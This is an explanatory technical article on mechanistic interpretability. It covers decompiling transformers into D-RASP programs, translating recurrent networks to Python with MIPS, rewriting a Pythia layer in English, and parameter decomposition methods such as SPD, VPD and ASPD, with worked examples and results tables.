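People who edit weights patch a network without reading most of it, much as a programmer can patch a compiled program without its source code. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023), interpretability researcher Chris Olah compared making networks with making software. Programmers write source code and compile it into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Training turns an objective directly into weights, with no source code at any stage. Olah aims to write the missing source code by working backwards from the weights. Refactoring that produces a program in a symbolic language is called decompiling.

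### Olah's comparison with compiled code

Olah compares a neural network to a compiled program. The weights correspond to the binary, and the architecture corresponds to the processor that runs it. A layer's activations correspond to the program's state at one moment, and a neuron or combination of neurons that represents a concept corresponds to a variable.

Hubinger (2019), in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, reported that Olah thinks the recovered code might run to tens of millions of lines, like the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system), but would still be faithful to the network and understandable with enough work. Hubinger stresses that this is his own interpretation of Olah's views. In a talk, Olah said that any interesting network is probably harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel, but he put the difficulty somewhere between trivial and impossible.

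Olah's evidence comes mostly from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 with roughly 7 million weights. A weight between two neurons is hard to interpret until one knows what both neurons detect. For example, a neuron that responds to cars has positive incoming weights for windows in the upper part of its field of view and for wheels in the lower part. His group understood the neurons that detect curves well enough to rewrite that circuit from scratch.

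Superposition is the main obstacle, because it makes a weight connect mixtures of concepts, so the weight has no simple interpretation. Olah sees more superposition in transformers than in vision models, and he expects the usefulness of the approach to depend on solving it. Size may matter less than expected. According to Hubinger, Olah expects networks to become easier to read as they improve, up to about human level, because weak networks lack the capacity for clean concepts. Beyond that level, the concepts might stay clean but become alien to people. Olah based this conjecture partly on InceptionV1 being easier to read than AlexNet, an older classifier.

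Olah's description doesn't specify how closely the code has to match the network. A colleague of his at OpenAI suggested that the readable version should be able to replace the original with no loss of accuracy. Requiring identical outputs would be too strict, since rounding in computer arithmetic already causes small differences.

*Reverse engineering using interpretability*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would go further and replace the network with the readable version. Developers would first train a large model they have no reason to trust, then use automated tools to describe in words what each of its components does. They would then build a new model in which each component is a small network trained to imitate a person computing the described function. If this worked, the descriptions would be correct because the new model had been built from them. But the method would require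 explaining nearly everything the original model does, which is more than an audit needs, and collecting the human examples would be expensive.

### A programming language shaped like a transformer

A language suited to this purpose, RASP, has existed since 2021. Its operations mirror the parts of a transformer, and theorists use it to work out which tasks transformers can solve. They knew how to turn a RASP program into a transformer, but not how to extract a short program from a transformer trained in the ordinary way. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for doing this, along with a dialect called D-RASP (Decompiled RASP).

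A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. For each position in the input, `token` holds a vector with a 1 in the slot for the token at that position and 0 everywhere else, and `pos` encodes the position itself in the same way. The program builds everything else from these two variables using four operations.

The first, `select`, does the scoring in an attention head. It takes two variables $q$ and $k$ and a matrix $A$, and computes a score for each position $i$ and each position $s$ up to $i$:

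$$\alpha(i,s) = q(i)^\top A\,k(s)$$

Next, `aggregate` turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average a variable $w$ over position $i$ and all earlier positions:

$$v(i) = \sum_{s\le i} \frac{e^{\alpha(i,s)}}{\sum_{s'\le i} e^{\alpha(i,s')}}\; w(s)$$

An `elementwise` operation corresponds to an MLP layer and applies a function to each position separately. Finally, `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. The program adds up the scores from all `project` operations and converts the total into a prediction.

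Suppose the input is "x y x" and every score is zero, so all positions count equally. At the third position, aggregating `token` gives two-thirds x and one-third y. Projecting this with the identity matrix gives x the higher score. These steps are a complete program that finds the most frequent token. Huang and colleagues extracted a program of this kind from networks trained on that task.

### The exact translation

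Huang and colleagues proved that any transformer built like GPT-2 has a D-RASP program with exactly the same outputs, and that one can write this program down directly from the weights. The proof assumes that layer normalisation is linear. This is a step before each layer that rescales the vector $x$ by its own standard deviation:

$$\frac{x-\bar x}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \quad\Rightarrow\quad (x-\bar x)\,\gamma' + \beta$$

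The left side is the ordinary step, with trained constants $\gamma$ and $\beta$. It isn't linear, because $\sigma(x)$ changes with the input. The right side replaces the division with a fixed factor $\gamma'$, and the theorem is exact only if this replacement changes nothing. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that further training can make language models as large as GPT-2 XL meet this condition with little loss of performance.

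With normalisation out of the way, the translation multiplies out the sums inside the network, much as Elhage and colleagues did for models without MLPs. The vector that enters the first layer is the sum of a token part, $E\cdot\texttt{token}$, and a position part, $P\cdot\texttt{pos}$. An attention head with query matrix $Q$ and key matrix $K$ therefore scores a pair of positions as

$$(E\,t_i + P\,p_i)^\top Q^\top K\,(E\,t_s + P\,p_s)$$

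where $t$ and $p$ are the values of `token` and `pos`. Multiplying this out gives four terms, and each becomes one `select`. The matrix for the token-token term is $E^\top Q^\top K E$, which has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry states how strongly one token draws on another, so a person can read it without knowing anything about the network's internal coordinates. Rotating the residual stream changes $E$, $Q$ and $K$ separately but leaves this product unchanged.

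The drawback is that the program can be very long. In a model with four layers and four heads per layer, each head makes a new version of every existing variable, so each layer's heads multiply the number of variables by five. Giving the MLP a separate line for each input then doubles that number. The number of variables therefore grows from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head also needs a `select` for every pair of variables, so the last layer's four heads alone need $4 \times 2{,}000^2$, or 16 million, lines. The full program has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer model with four heads.

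### Cutting the program down

A faithful program of 16 million lines is no easier to understand than the weights. Huang and colleagues therefore delete every part that the output doesn't depend on, without writing out the whole program. They first prune connections between whole components, each of which stands for many lines. They then unfold the surviving connections into separate paths and prune those, and finally prune the individual `select` terms.

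Every connection has a gate, a number that training can push towards open or closed. Closing a gate replaces the signal with a constant vector, so the connection no longer carries any information about the input. Training also chooses this constant to do as little damage as possible. The gates and constants together minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(M \,\|\, M_{\text{pruned}}\right) + \lambda \cdot (\text{expected number of open gates})$$

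The first term measures how far the pruned model's output probabilities are from the original's. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter program that matches the original model less well, so Huang and colleagues try many values. In the same process, they fit the fixed factors that replace layer normalisation and try to split each MLP into a sum of smaller ones that each take one input.

The procedure then tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with entries from a library of simple ones. For instance, one library matrix selects positions whose token equals the current one, and another selects the position just before. One library function sets a vector's largest entry to 1 and the others to 0. If no library matrix fits, the procedure looks for a matrix with few nonzero entries, all whole numbers. In the published programs, library entries replaced 34% of the `select` operations,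 30% of the projections and 19% of the MLP operations. People have to interpret the rest from heat maps or outputs on sample inputs.

A program counts as a success if it matches the original model on at least 90% of test inputs. It matches on an input if it makes the same prediction as the model at every position that counted in training. For 50-token answers, the 90% threshold implies about 99.8% agreement per token if errors are independent. Huang and colleagues chose the threshold by common sense, and they report the shortest program that reaches it. Across the models they decompiled, the finished programs matched on 95% of inputs on average.

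### A program for matching brackets

One of the shortest extracted programs comes from a one-layer network with two heads and vectors of 256 numbers. The network read strings of opening brackets (written a) and closing brackets (b), nested at most four deep. At each step it had to output every symbol that could legally come next. Here is the whole program, with its variables renamed:

```
shares     = aggregate(select = none, value = token)
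allowed    = elementwise(shares)
scores     = project(allowed, matrix = identity)
prediction = sigmoid(scores)
```

The first line averages over everything read so far with equal weights. It gives the share $A$ of opening brackets, the share $B$ of closing brackets and the share $S$ of the marker that begins every string. The second line applies a threshold rule to these shares:

- a is allowed if $A - B < 4S$
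- b is allowed if $A > B$
- the string may end if $A = B$

The third line passes the results on unchanged, and the sigmoid in the fourth turns each score into a separate yes or no.

The rule includes the start marker because an average loses the absolute counts. The marker occurs once, so its share, $S$, is 1 divided by the number of symbols, and the counts can be recovered from it. After "a a a", the shares are $A = 3/4$, $B = 0$ and $S = 1/4$. Since $A$ is less than $4S$, which is 1, a fourth opening bracket is allowed. After "a a a a", $A$ and $4S$ are both 4/5, so a fifth is not allowed.

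The four lines by themselves don't contain this rule. No library function fitted the second line, so Huang and colleagues worked out the thresholds from its outputs on sample inputs. For networks trained to handle depths of 2 and 12, they found more complicated versions of the same algorithm that average a and b with unequal weights.

A two-layer network trained to copy a list of distinct numbers needed no such inspection, because library entries covered every operation. The first `select` and `aggregate` record at each position which number came before it. The second pair finds the position whose recorded number equals the current one and outputs the number there. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 23, the second pair finds the 6, because 23 is recorded there, and the network writes 6. Researchers had already found this mechanism by hand in language models, where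 they call it an induction head.

### Which networks could be decompiled

Theorists had conjectured that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also solve longer ones. If this happens because the transformer contains the short program, decompiling should work on networks that generalise to longer inputs and fail on the others. Huang and colleagues tested this prediction on networks with one to four layers, vectors of 16 to 256 numbers, and at most about 3 million weights excluding embeddings. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150.

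Networks generalised on eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, and decompiling worked for all eight. It failed on the other three (copying strings with repeated symbols, parity and binary addition), where no network generalised. The experiments also included 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by simple rules. Networks generalised on 14 of these, and decompiling worked for nine. It failed on the three where networks did not generalise. The table shows some of the networks.

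| Task | Layers, heads per layer, vector size | Correct on inputs of 101–150 tokens | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent token | 4, 4, 256 | 99.7% | Yes |
| Sorting | 1, 1, 256 | 100.0% | Yes |
| Copying distinct numbers | 2, 1, 64 | 99.1% | Yes |
| Copying distinct numbers | 4, 4, 256 | 0.0% | No |
| Brackets, depth 4 | 1, 2, 256 | 98.3% | Yes |
| Brackets, depth 3 | 1, 1, 16 | 100.0% | No |
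| Parity | 4, 4, 256 | 63.2% | No |
| Binary addition | 4, 2, 64 | 0.0% | No |

The two copying networks show that the result depends on the individual network as well as the task. Both were perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens, but only the smaller one had learned an algorithm that also worked on longer lists. On the task of finding the most frequent token, pruning cut the 16-million-line program to three lines, and the one-layer network's 56-line program became an equivalent three-line program. Networks trained from different random starting points also tended to produce similar programs. In ten runs on this task, pruning left seven different sets of connections, but all ten networks reduced to the same program.

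Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to decompile networks that don't generalise to the networks themselves, which probably rely on a tangle of heuristics. That is plausible, but part of the failure comes from the test's design. A program had to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including lengths at which the network's own answers were wrong and erratic. When the researchers required a match only up to 50 tokens, they could decompile three of six such networks. They still could not decompile the other three, although those networks gave nearly perfect answers at those lengths.

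Failure to decompile a network is also only weak evidence that it contains no short program. In all five languages where a network generalised but decompiling failed, the obstacle was layer normalisation, which could not be made linear without changing the outputs too much. Theory predicts that one of the five has no short program of the relevant kind. Another is brackets of depth 3, but the networks for depths 2, 4 and 12 all turned out to count brackets, and it would be odd if the depth-3 network did something very different. A network also doesn't have to generalise to be decompiled. When Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight tasks, at least three that failed on long inputs could be decompiled.

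The theorem covers transformers that store a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does. Most current language models encode position differently. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a short program, because its training data is too varied. They think it more likely that such models contain short programs for particular tasks, as induction heads suggest, but they haven't tested this.

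### From recurrent networks to Python

*Opening the AI black box*, by Michaud, Liao and colleagues, describes MIPS, an earlier system that translates recurrent networks into Python. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and store information from earlier items in a vector called the hidden state.

MIPS first searches for the simplest recurrent network that solves a task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights without changing what the network computes. Many settings of the weights are equivalent, so MIPS can pick a convenient one. Liao (2024), in *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describes this step as using the network's symmetries to bring it into a standard form.

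In a network trained on discrete data, the hidden states tend to fall into separate clusters, often arranged in a regular grid. MIPS labels each cluster with whole numbers or bits, which turns the network into a lookup table that gives the next state for every combination of state and input. It then searches for short formulas that reproduce the table and prints them as Python.

In one compact example, a network adds two binary numbers, reading them one digit at a time. Its hidden states form four clusters, which can be labeled with two bits. These bits turn out to be the digit to write and the digit to carry. For instance, when the network reads 1 and 1 with nothing carried, it moves to the state "write 0, carry 1". The resulting program is the ripple adder, the binary version of the digit-by-digit decimal addition that children learn.

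MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks. GPT-4, then a leading language model, solved 30 when Michaud and colleagues had it write code from a description of each task in words. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 failed, and failed 11 that GPT-4 solved. GPT-4 worked from descriptions rather than networks, so the comparison doesn't test whether it can interpret a network. The MIPS procedure also includes choosing which network to decompile, so its score doesn't show how often it would succeed on one that somebody else had trained. The hidden states of transformers cluster less neatly, and extending the method to large transformers remains an open problem.

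### Networks that started as programs

Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. It is convenient for testing decompilers because the original program is known in advance. It can also supply unlimited training data for neural network decompilers.

One such decompiler is a transformer trained on about 550,000 pairs of weights and programs, made by compiling random RASP programs with Tracr. Given new weights, it wrote a program that did the same thing as the original 73% of the time. About a quarter of its programs matched the original line by line, and most of the other correct ones differed in details such as the order of independent steps.

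Decompiling Tracr's networks is much easier than decompiling a trained network. Tracr's weight matrices are mostly zeros, with the rest in clear geometric patterns, and they have no superposition. Every test network was also compiled from a short program, whereas a trained network may not have one. The developer discarded programs that Tracr could not compile, along with the largest tenth of the networks. The decompiler still had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiled, a ratio that would be prohibitive for large models. Huang and colleagues mention several other attempts to recover programs from Tracr's networks, and point out that their own method works on networks trained in the standard way.

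### Rewriting part of a language model in English

English is a far more flexible target language than RASP or Python. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) rewrote part of one layer of Pythia 160M, a real but small language model, as a list of English descriptions. This is close to the LessWrong proposal, in which each component would imitate a human, except that a language model takes the human's place.

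They first replaced the MLP in the sixth layer with a transcoder, the wide, sparsely active imitation of a layer described earlier. It had 32,768 units, and only the 32 most active could be on for any one token. A language model then read the texts that activated each unit and explained in one sentence what they had in common.

Paulo and Belrose then replaced the half of the transcoder that computes which units are active with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct. For each unit, they gave Llama the explanation and the text so far, and it rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the unit should respond to the last token. They kept the 32 highest values, fed them through the other half of the transcoder, which still consisted of ordinary weights, and ran the rest of Pythia to get its prediction. Testing this on 10,000 pieces of text took about 327 million ratings.

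Llama's raw ratings were far too high, and using them directly made Pythia perform like a barely trained model. Paulo and Belrose therefore recalibrated each unit's ratings to have the same distribution as its true activations. For example, if a unit is active on 1% of tokens, only the top 1% of its ratings stay above zero.

Even then, the English version increased the loss, the measure of prediction error, by an amount statistically similar to replacing the transcoder's sparse output with zeros. Inserting the transcoder had already reduced Pythia to the level of a version trained on a quarter of its data. Replacing all the transcoder's activations with Llama's predictions reduced it further, to the level of a version trained on 10 to 15%. When Paulo and Belrose replaced only the units with the best explanations, the result was only slightly better than setting those units to zero, and when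 they chose units at random it was worse. A sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at the same layer gave similar results.

Paulo and Belrose blame explanations that are too vague. For a typical explanation, Llama correctly recognised about 80% of the cases in which the unit was inactive. With 32,768 units, that error rate produces about 6,500 false alarms for each token, when only 32 units are active. Even 99% accuracy on inactive units would produce around 330 false alarms. Recalibration removes most of these false alarms, but it also switches off many units that Llama had correctly marked as active.

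The result was sensitive to the recalibration method. They had estimated the distribution of Llama's ratings from 10,000 texts. When they used the empirical distribution instead, the rewritten model did better than the one with zeros. They expect a sample of 100,000 would also have helped, but checking would have cost too much.

They conclude that current explanations are not nearly good enough for a rewrite, and that an explanation must specify when a unit is off as well as when it is on. They suggest showing the language model that writes the explanations pairs of very similar units, so that it has to describe the difference between them.

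## The case for splitting a network's weights into simple parts

Paulo and Belrose had to replace a layer of Pythia with a transcoder before they could describe the layer in English, and that replacement alone made the model much worse. Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and their colleagues, several of them at the company Goodfire, raise the more basic objection that a transcoder can carry out computations the original layer could not, so it may reach the same outputs in a different way. Their approach, parameter decomposition, instead splits the network's own weights into a sum of simple pieces and works out which pieces the network needs on each input.

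*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives two practical reasons for splitting the weights instead of describing the network in transcoder units. Changing the network means changing its weights, and a description in transcoder units doesn't show which ones to change. It is also hard to predict from such a description how the network will behave on kinds of text that nobody has studied. Pieces of the weights avoid this mismatch between the description and the network, because any selection of them adds up to weights that the original architecture could have.

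### Four demands on the pieces

The approach assumes that a network doesn't use all its weights on every input. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of a model whose weights encode that Paris is the capital of France. On a prompt that doesn't need this fact, removing it from the weights shouldn't make the model any worse. Weights can be idle for simple reasons, since a piece that reads from one direction contributes nothing when the activations are at right angles to that direction, and a ReLU neuron that is off passes nothing on.

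Bushnaq and colleagues look for pieces that meet four demands:

- They add up to the network's original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- One can remove the pieces it doesn't need, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output.
- Each piece involves as little computation as possible.

The requirement about combinations is the strictest. Suppose that on some input one piece adds 5 to the score for a word and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all the seemingly idle pieces at once would count both as unneeded. But removing only one shifts the score by 5, so both count as needed under the stricter test.

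This demand also rules out explanations that are just lookup tables. For every training text $x$, one could invent a set of weights $\theta_x$ that gives the original network's output on $x$, and declare it the only piece needed there. This would match every training output without anyone having looked inside the network. It fails the test because leaving on the pieces invented for other texts would disturb the output on $x$. Bushnaq and colleagues also want to be able to combine explanations. If one set of pieces accounts for the output on one text and a different set accounts for the output on another, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

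### From APD to SPD

The original method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), dates from early 2025. Each of its pieces was a complete set of weights, as large as the network. For each input, APD used gradients to estimate each piece's importance, ran the network again with only the $k$ most important pieces, and trained the pieces to reproduce the original output. It also trained them to add up to the original weights, and it penalised high-rank matrices.

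*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three problems with APD. Storing many pieces, each the size of the network, takes far too much memory. Users have to choose $k$ in advance without knowing how many pieces a real network uses on an input, and even in toy models APD found the right pieces only within a narrow range of settings. Finally, gradients are often a poor guide to a piece's importance because they measure the effect of a tiny change, not of removing the piece.

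Their new method, SPD, splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices, which they call subcomponents. Like ROME's update, a subcomponent is a column vector times a row vector, and it acts on an input $x$ as follows:

$$(u v^\top)\,x = (v\cdot x)\,u$$

A subcomponent measures how much of the direction $v$ is present in $x$ and writes that amount along $u$. In the language model described below, the decomposed matrices hold about 28 million weights, so an APD piece would consist of 28 million numbers, while a subcomponent has at most 3,840. The 38,912 pieces in that decomposition would require about a trillion numbers as APD pieces, but require fewer than 150 million as subcomponents. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can also represent computations in superposition.

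SPD trains small networks to predict how much of each subcomponent can be removed on a given input, instead of using $k$ or gradient estimates of importance. It checks the predictions by removing random amounts. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models APD had been tried on, and in two harder ones that APD could barely handle.

Random removal turned out to be too weak a test for language models. Bushnaq and colleagues found that after training with random removal alone, a deliberate search could still find combinations to remove that made the output worse than random. This can happen when idle subcomponents cancel each other out. Suppose there are 100 of them, and half push a score up by 1 while half push it down by 1. Removing a random amount of each typically shifts the score by only about 3, because the changes also mostly cancel. Removing exactly the 50 that push the score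 down raises it by 50.

### How VPD works

The latest version, VPD (adVersarial Parameter Decomposition), appeared in May 2026 and searches for the worst combinations during training. It writes weight matrix number $l$ as

$$W^l = \sum_c u_c^l\,(v_c^l)^\top + \Delta^l$$

where the remainder $\Delta^l$ is whatever the subcomponents fail to capture. The remainder makes the sum exact, so the complete decomposition is an exact refactoring of the network. VPD always counts it as unneeded.

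A second network, a transformer that reads the original model's activations from all layers, predicts which subcomponents the model needs. For subcomponent $c$ at token $t$ of text $b$, it outputs a causal importance $g_{b,t,c}^l$ between 0 and 1. An importance of 0 is a prediction that one can remove the subcomponent by any amount, and an importance of 1 means that it has to stay. VPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask $m$, which depends on its importance $g$ and on a number $r$ between 0 and 1 (all three have the same indices, left out here):

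$$m = 1 - (1-g)(1-r)$$

The mask is 1 for any value of $r$ when the importance is 1, and can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 when the importance is 0. If the importance is 0.2 and $r$ is 0.5, the mask is 0.6, so 60% of the subcomponent remains. The masked subcomponents and a masked remainder add up to a new matrix $W'^l(r)$, which differs from token to token. Ideally, the network's predictions would stay nearly the same for every choice of $r$.

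Nobody can test every choice, so training samples them in two ways. The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

The adversarial and stochastic terms both measure how far the masked network's predictions are from the original's, averaged over $B$ texts:

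$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_b D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x_b\mid W),\; f(x_b\mid W'(r))\big)$$

For the stochastic term, $r$ is random, and the masks apply to a random selection of the weight matrices. For the adversarial term, gradient ascent adjusts $r$ to maximise the difference, while the rest of training minimises it.

With these two terms alone, the importance network could rate every subcomponent 1 and so prevent any removal. The importance term therefore penalises high ratings, averaged over all $BT$ tokens in the batch:

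$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{b,t,l,c} |g_{b,t,c}^l|^p$$

The exponent $p$ starts at 2, which makes training easier, and falls steadily to 0.4. An importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the penalty at the start but about 0.4 at the end, when the penalty is closer to a count of the subcomponents with an importance above zero.

The frequency term is there because a rank-one matrix can still combine unrelated mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of subcomponents that did one job when the activations pointed along $v$ and another when they pointed the opposite way. The importance term doesn't reward splitting such a subcomponent in two, since the model would need one half or the other just as often as it needed the whole. They therefore added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the frequency of use:

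$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} = \frac{1}{BT}\sum_{b,t,l,c} |g_{b,t,c}^l|^p\,\log_2\Big(1+\sum_{b',t'} |g_{b',t',c}^l|^p\Big)$$

In a batch of 1,000 tokens, a subcomponent with an importance of 1 on 500 of them incurs a penalty of 4.48. Splitting it into two subcomponents that divide those tokens equally lowers the total penalty to 3.99. The logarithm has a justification in information theory. Errors in a frequently used subcomponent do damage more often, so describing it accurately enough takes more bits. But Bushnaq and colleagues say they arrived at the formula mostly by trial and error. The last term, $\mathcal{L}_\Delta$, keeps the remainder small.

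An adversary that could choose $r$ freely for each text would be too strict a test. A network in superposition may contain many idle circuits that each add a little noise, which normally cancels, as in the example with 100 subcomponents. The adversary could break a decomposition that people would regard as correct by keeping only the noise of one sign. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore limit how much it can tailor its choices to individual texts. In training, one set of values for $r$ carries over from batch to batch, and the adversary adjusts it only three times per batch. When they evaluate the finished decomposition, they use the same values for every text in a batch. The adversary can still exploit a flaw that affects many texts, but not the noise in a single text.

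### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of the Pile, a public text collection. They decomposed all 24 matrices in its attention and MLP layers but left out the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. On average the model needed 205 of them per token, or eight to nine per matrix, whereas the matrices can have a rank of 768. The second layer had only 848 active subcomponents, compared with 3,709 in the first and 3,472 in the last.

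The table shows how well the model predicts text with different sets of subcomponents switched on. The last column gives the share of the original training run that would have produced an equally good model.

| What stays switched on | Prediction loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed subcomponents and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
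| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The model gets worse when all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents are removed, so they evidently still contribute something. VPD doesn't train directly for removing them all at once. Bushnaq and colleagues consider their figures better than the 10% from the sparse autoencoder test on GPT-4, which replaced the activations of only one layer. They acknowledge that this comparison assumes the two models used their training compute about equally well. GPT-4 is also so much larger that equal percentages wouldn't mean an equal loss of ability.

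The adversarial test gave worse results. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, the masked model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83. The divergence rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would score 10.8 at most. Removing some combinations of supposedly idle subcomponents therefore ruins the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training could make the decomposition much more robust, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest making sure that it survives the removals people are likely to make.

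### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with ordinary transcoders and with cross-layer transcoders, whose units can write to several later layers. They replaced all four MLP layers of the same model at once. At a given level of sparsity, VPD increased the prediction loss less than the transcoders did, whether sparsity was measured by active units per matrix, active units per MLP layer or total active parameters.

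The comparison favours VPD because VPD is trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to copy the output of each layer. When the methods were trained and scored on matching objectives, VPD no longer beat the transcoders on every measure, but it held up better when the test differed from the training objective.

The researchers measured interpretability with an intruder test. A language model is given several texts on which a unit is active and one on which it isn't, and has to pick the odd one out. This is easier if the active texts have something in common. VPD's subcomponents did much better once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. With that cutoff, the subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than transcoders trained on the final output. The cutoff seems reasonable, since applying it to the model raises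 the prediction loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

VPD's clearest advantage is that it is less prone to feature splitting. When a transcoder or sparse autoencoder gets more units, it tends to split broad, reusable ones into narrower ones that each cover fewer contexts. The number of concepts it finds then depends partly on how many units the researcher gave it. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, twice and four times the original number of subcomponents, the number in use, sparsity and accuracy all stayed roughly constant. Transcoders, by contrast, used more units when the number available rose from 4,000 to 32,000.

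The difference arises because unneeded subcomponents must be able to stay or go in any combination. Suppose part of a network copies a two-dimensional vector unchanged. Two subcomponents can do this, one for each axis, and the input $(0.71, 0.71)$ needs both. A decomposition could try to use just one for this input by adding a subcomponent $vv^\top$, with $v = (0.71, 0.71)$, which produces the right output by itself. But the subcomponent for the first axis would then count as unneeded, so a mask might leave it on. It would add $(0.71, 0)$ to the output, giving $(1.42, 0.71)$, which is too long and points in the wrong direction. The added subcomponent only works if all the others are off, and VPD's masks repeatedly switch them on.

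### An attention behaviour spread over several heads

Methods like transcoders have been difficult to extend from MLP layers to attention. Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but some computations are spread over several heads. VPD can treat an attention matrix like any other weight matrix. One matrix produces the queries for all the heads in a layer, and another produces the keys. Each has a block of rows for each head, so one subcomponent can write to several heads at once.

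This gives a way to split up the scores that determine where each head attends. Before scaling, the score in head $h$ for a current token $t$ and an earlier token $s$ is a sum over pairs of one query subcomponent $c$ and one key subcomponent $c'$:

$$\sum_{c,c'} (v_{Q,c}\cdot x_t)\;\big(u_{Q,c}^h\cdot R_{t-s}\,u_{K,c'}^h\big)\;(v_{K,c'}\cdot x_s)$$

The outer factors measure how strongly the two subcomponents respond to their tokens. The middle factor measures how well the subcomponents match in head $h$. This model encodes position through a rotation $R$ in the middle factor, which depends on the distance between the tokens. In the model's second layer, 15 query and 48 key subcomponents were in use, so there are 720 pairs to examine.

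One head in that layer gives around 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several others do the same less strongly. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to one pair of subcomponents that the model needs on nearly every token. In several heads, the pair's middle factor is largest at short distances. When they removed query subcomponents one at a time, attention to recent tokens fell greatly only when they removed the pair's query subcomponent. Subtracting the pair's contribution from the attention scores eliminated attention to recent tokens in all the heads where it had been strong.

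Several heads may share the behaviour because each can copy only a small part of a token's vector. The heads seemed to read mostly different parts, so several together would carry more information forward. Bushnaq and colleagues call this evidence weak.

The same query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that vary from head to head. A division into heads would have hidden that the two behaviours share a part. The query subcomponent is almost always on, and VPD found it even though the method's penalties favour subcomponents that the model rarely needs.

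Another pair detects phrases such as "it is" and "it seems". Its query subcomponent responds to verbs like "is" in most contexts, but the importance network usually rates it as unneeded after "she" or "they", where there is no matching key. The detector is rather crude, since a verb late in a text often attends to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

### What the pieces leave unexplained

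To study how the parts work together, Bushnaq and colleagues drew attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each subcomponent influences later ones on a particular prompt. Their graphs for one prediction, that "her" follows "The princess lost", contained either six or 150 subcomponents, depending on how strictly they tested which ones mattered. The researchers don't regard these graphs as explanations of the computation, because each link is just a number and nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone. The numbers can also be wrong, because they come from gradients. If an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change to its scores has almost no effect, even though removing the subcomponent that produces those scores could have a large one.

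They also lack a good general measure of simplicity. VPD looks for a short description of the weights that the model uses on an input, but the computation those weights perform could still be complicated. Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so mechanisms that span several matrices have to be assembled afterwards. The current grouping algorithm only groups subcomponents that the model needs at the same token, so it could miss an induction head, whose query and key parts may work at different tokens.

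### Uniqueness and larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that weights alone don't determine how to split them. For example, the two-dimensional identity matrix is the sum of two rank-one matrices along the axes, and also the sum of two along the diagonals. VPD also checks which pieces matter on real text. Cao and colleagues object that this check relies partly on the model's final output, which is far removed from a matrix deep inside a large model.

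Their alternative, ASPD (Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition), ties each rank-one piece to a feature of the activations. An encoder similar to a sparse autoencoder's decides which features are active at token $t$, and each active feature switches on one piece. The pieces then have to reproduce the output of the matrix itself:

$$W x_t \approx \sum_c g_{t,c}\,(v_c\cdot x_t)\,u_c$$

The encoder's features must also reconstruct the activations they came from. Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models and ran an intruder test with five texts, where guessing scores 0.20.

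| Model | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124M) | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

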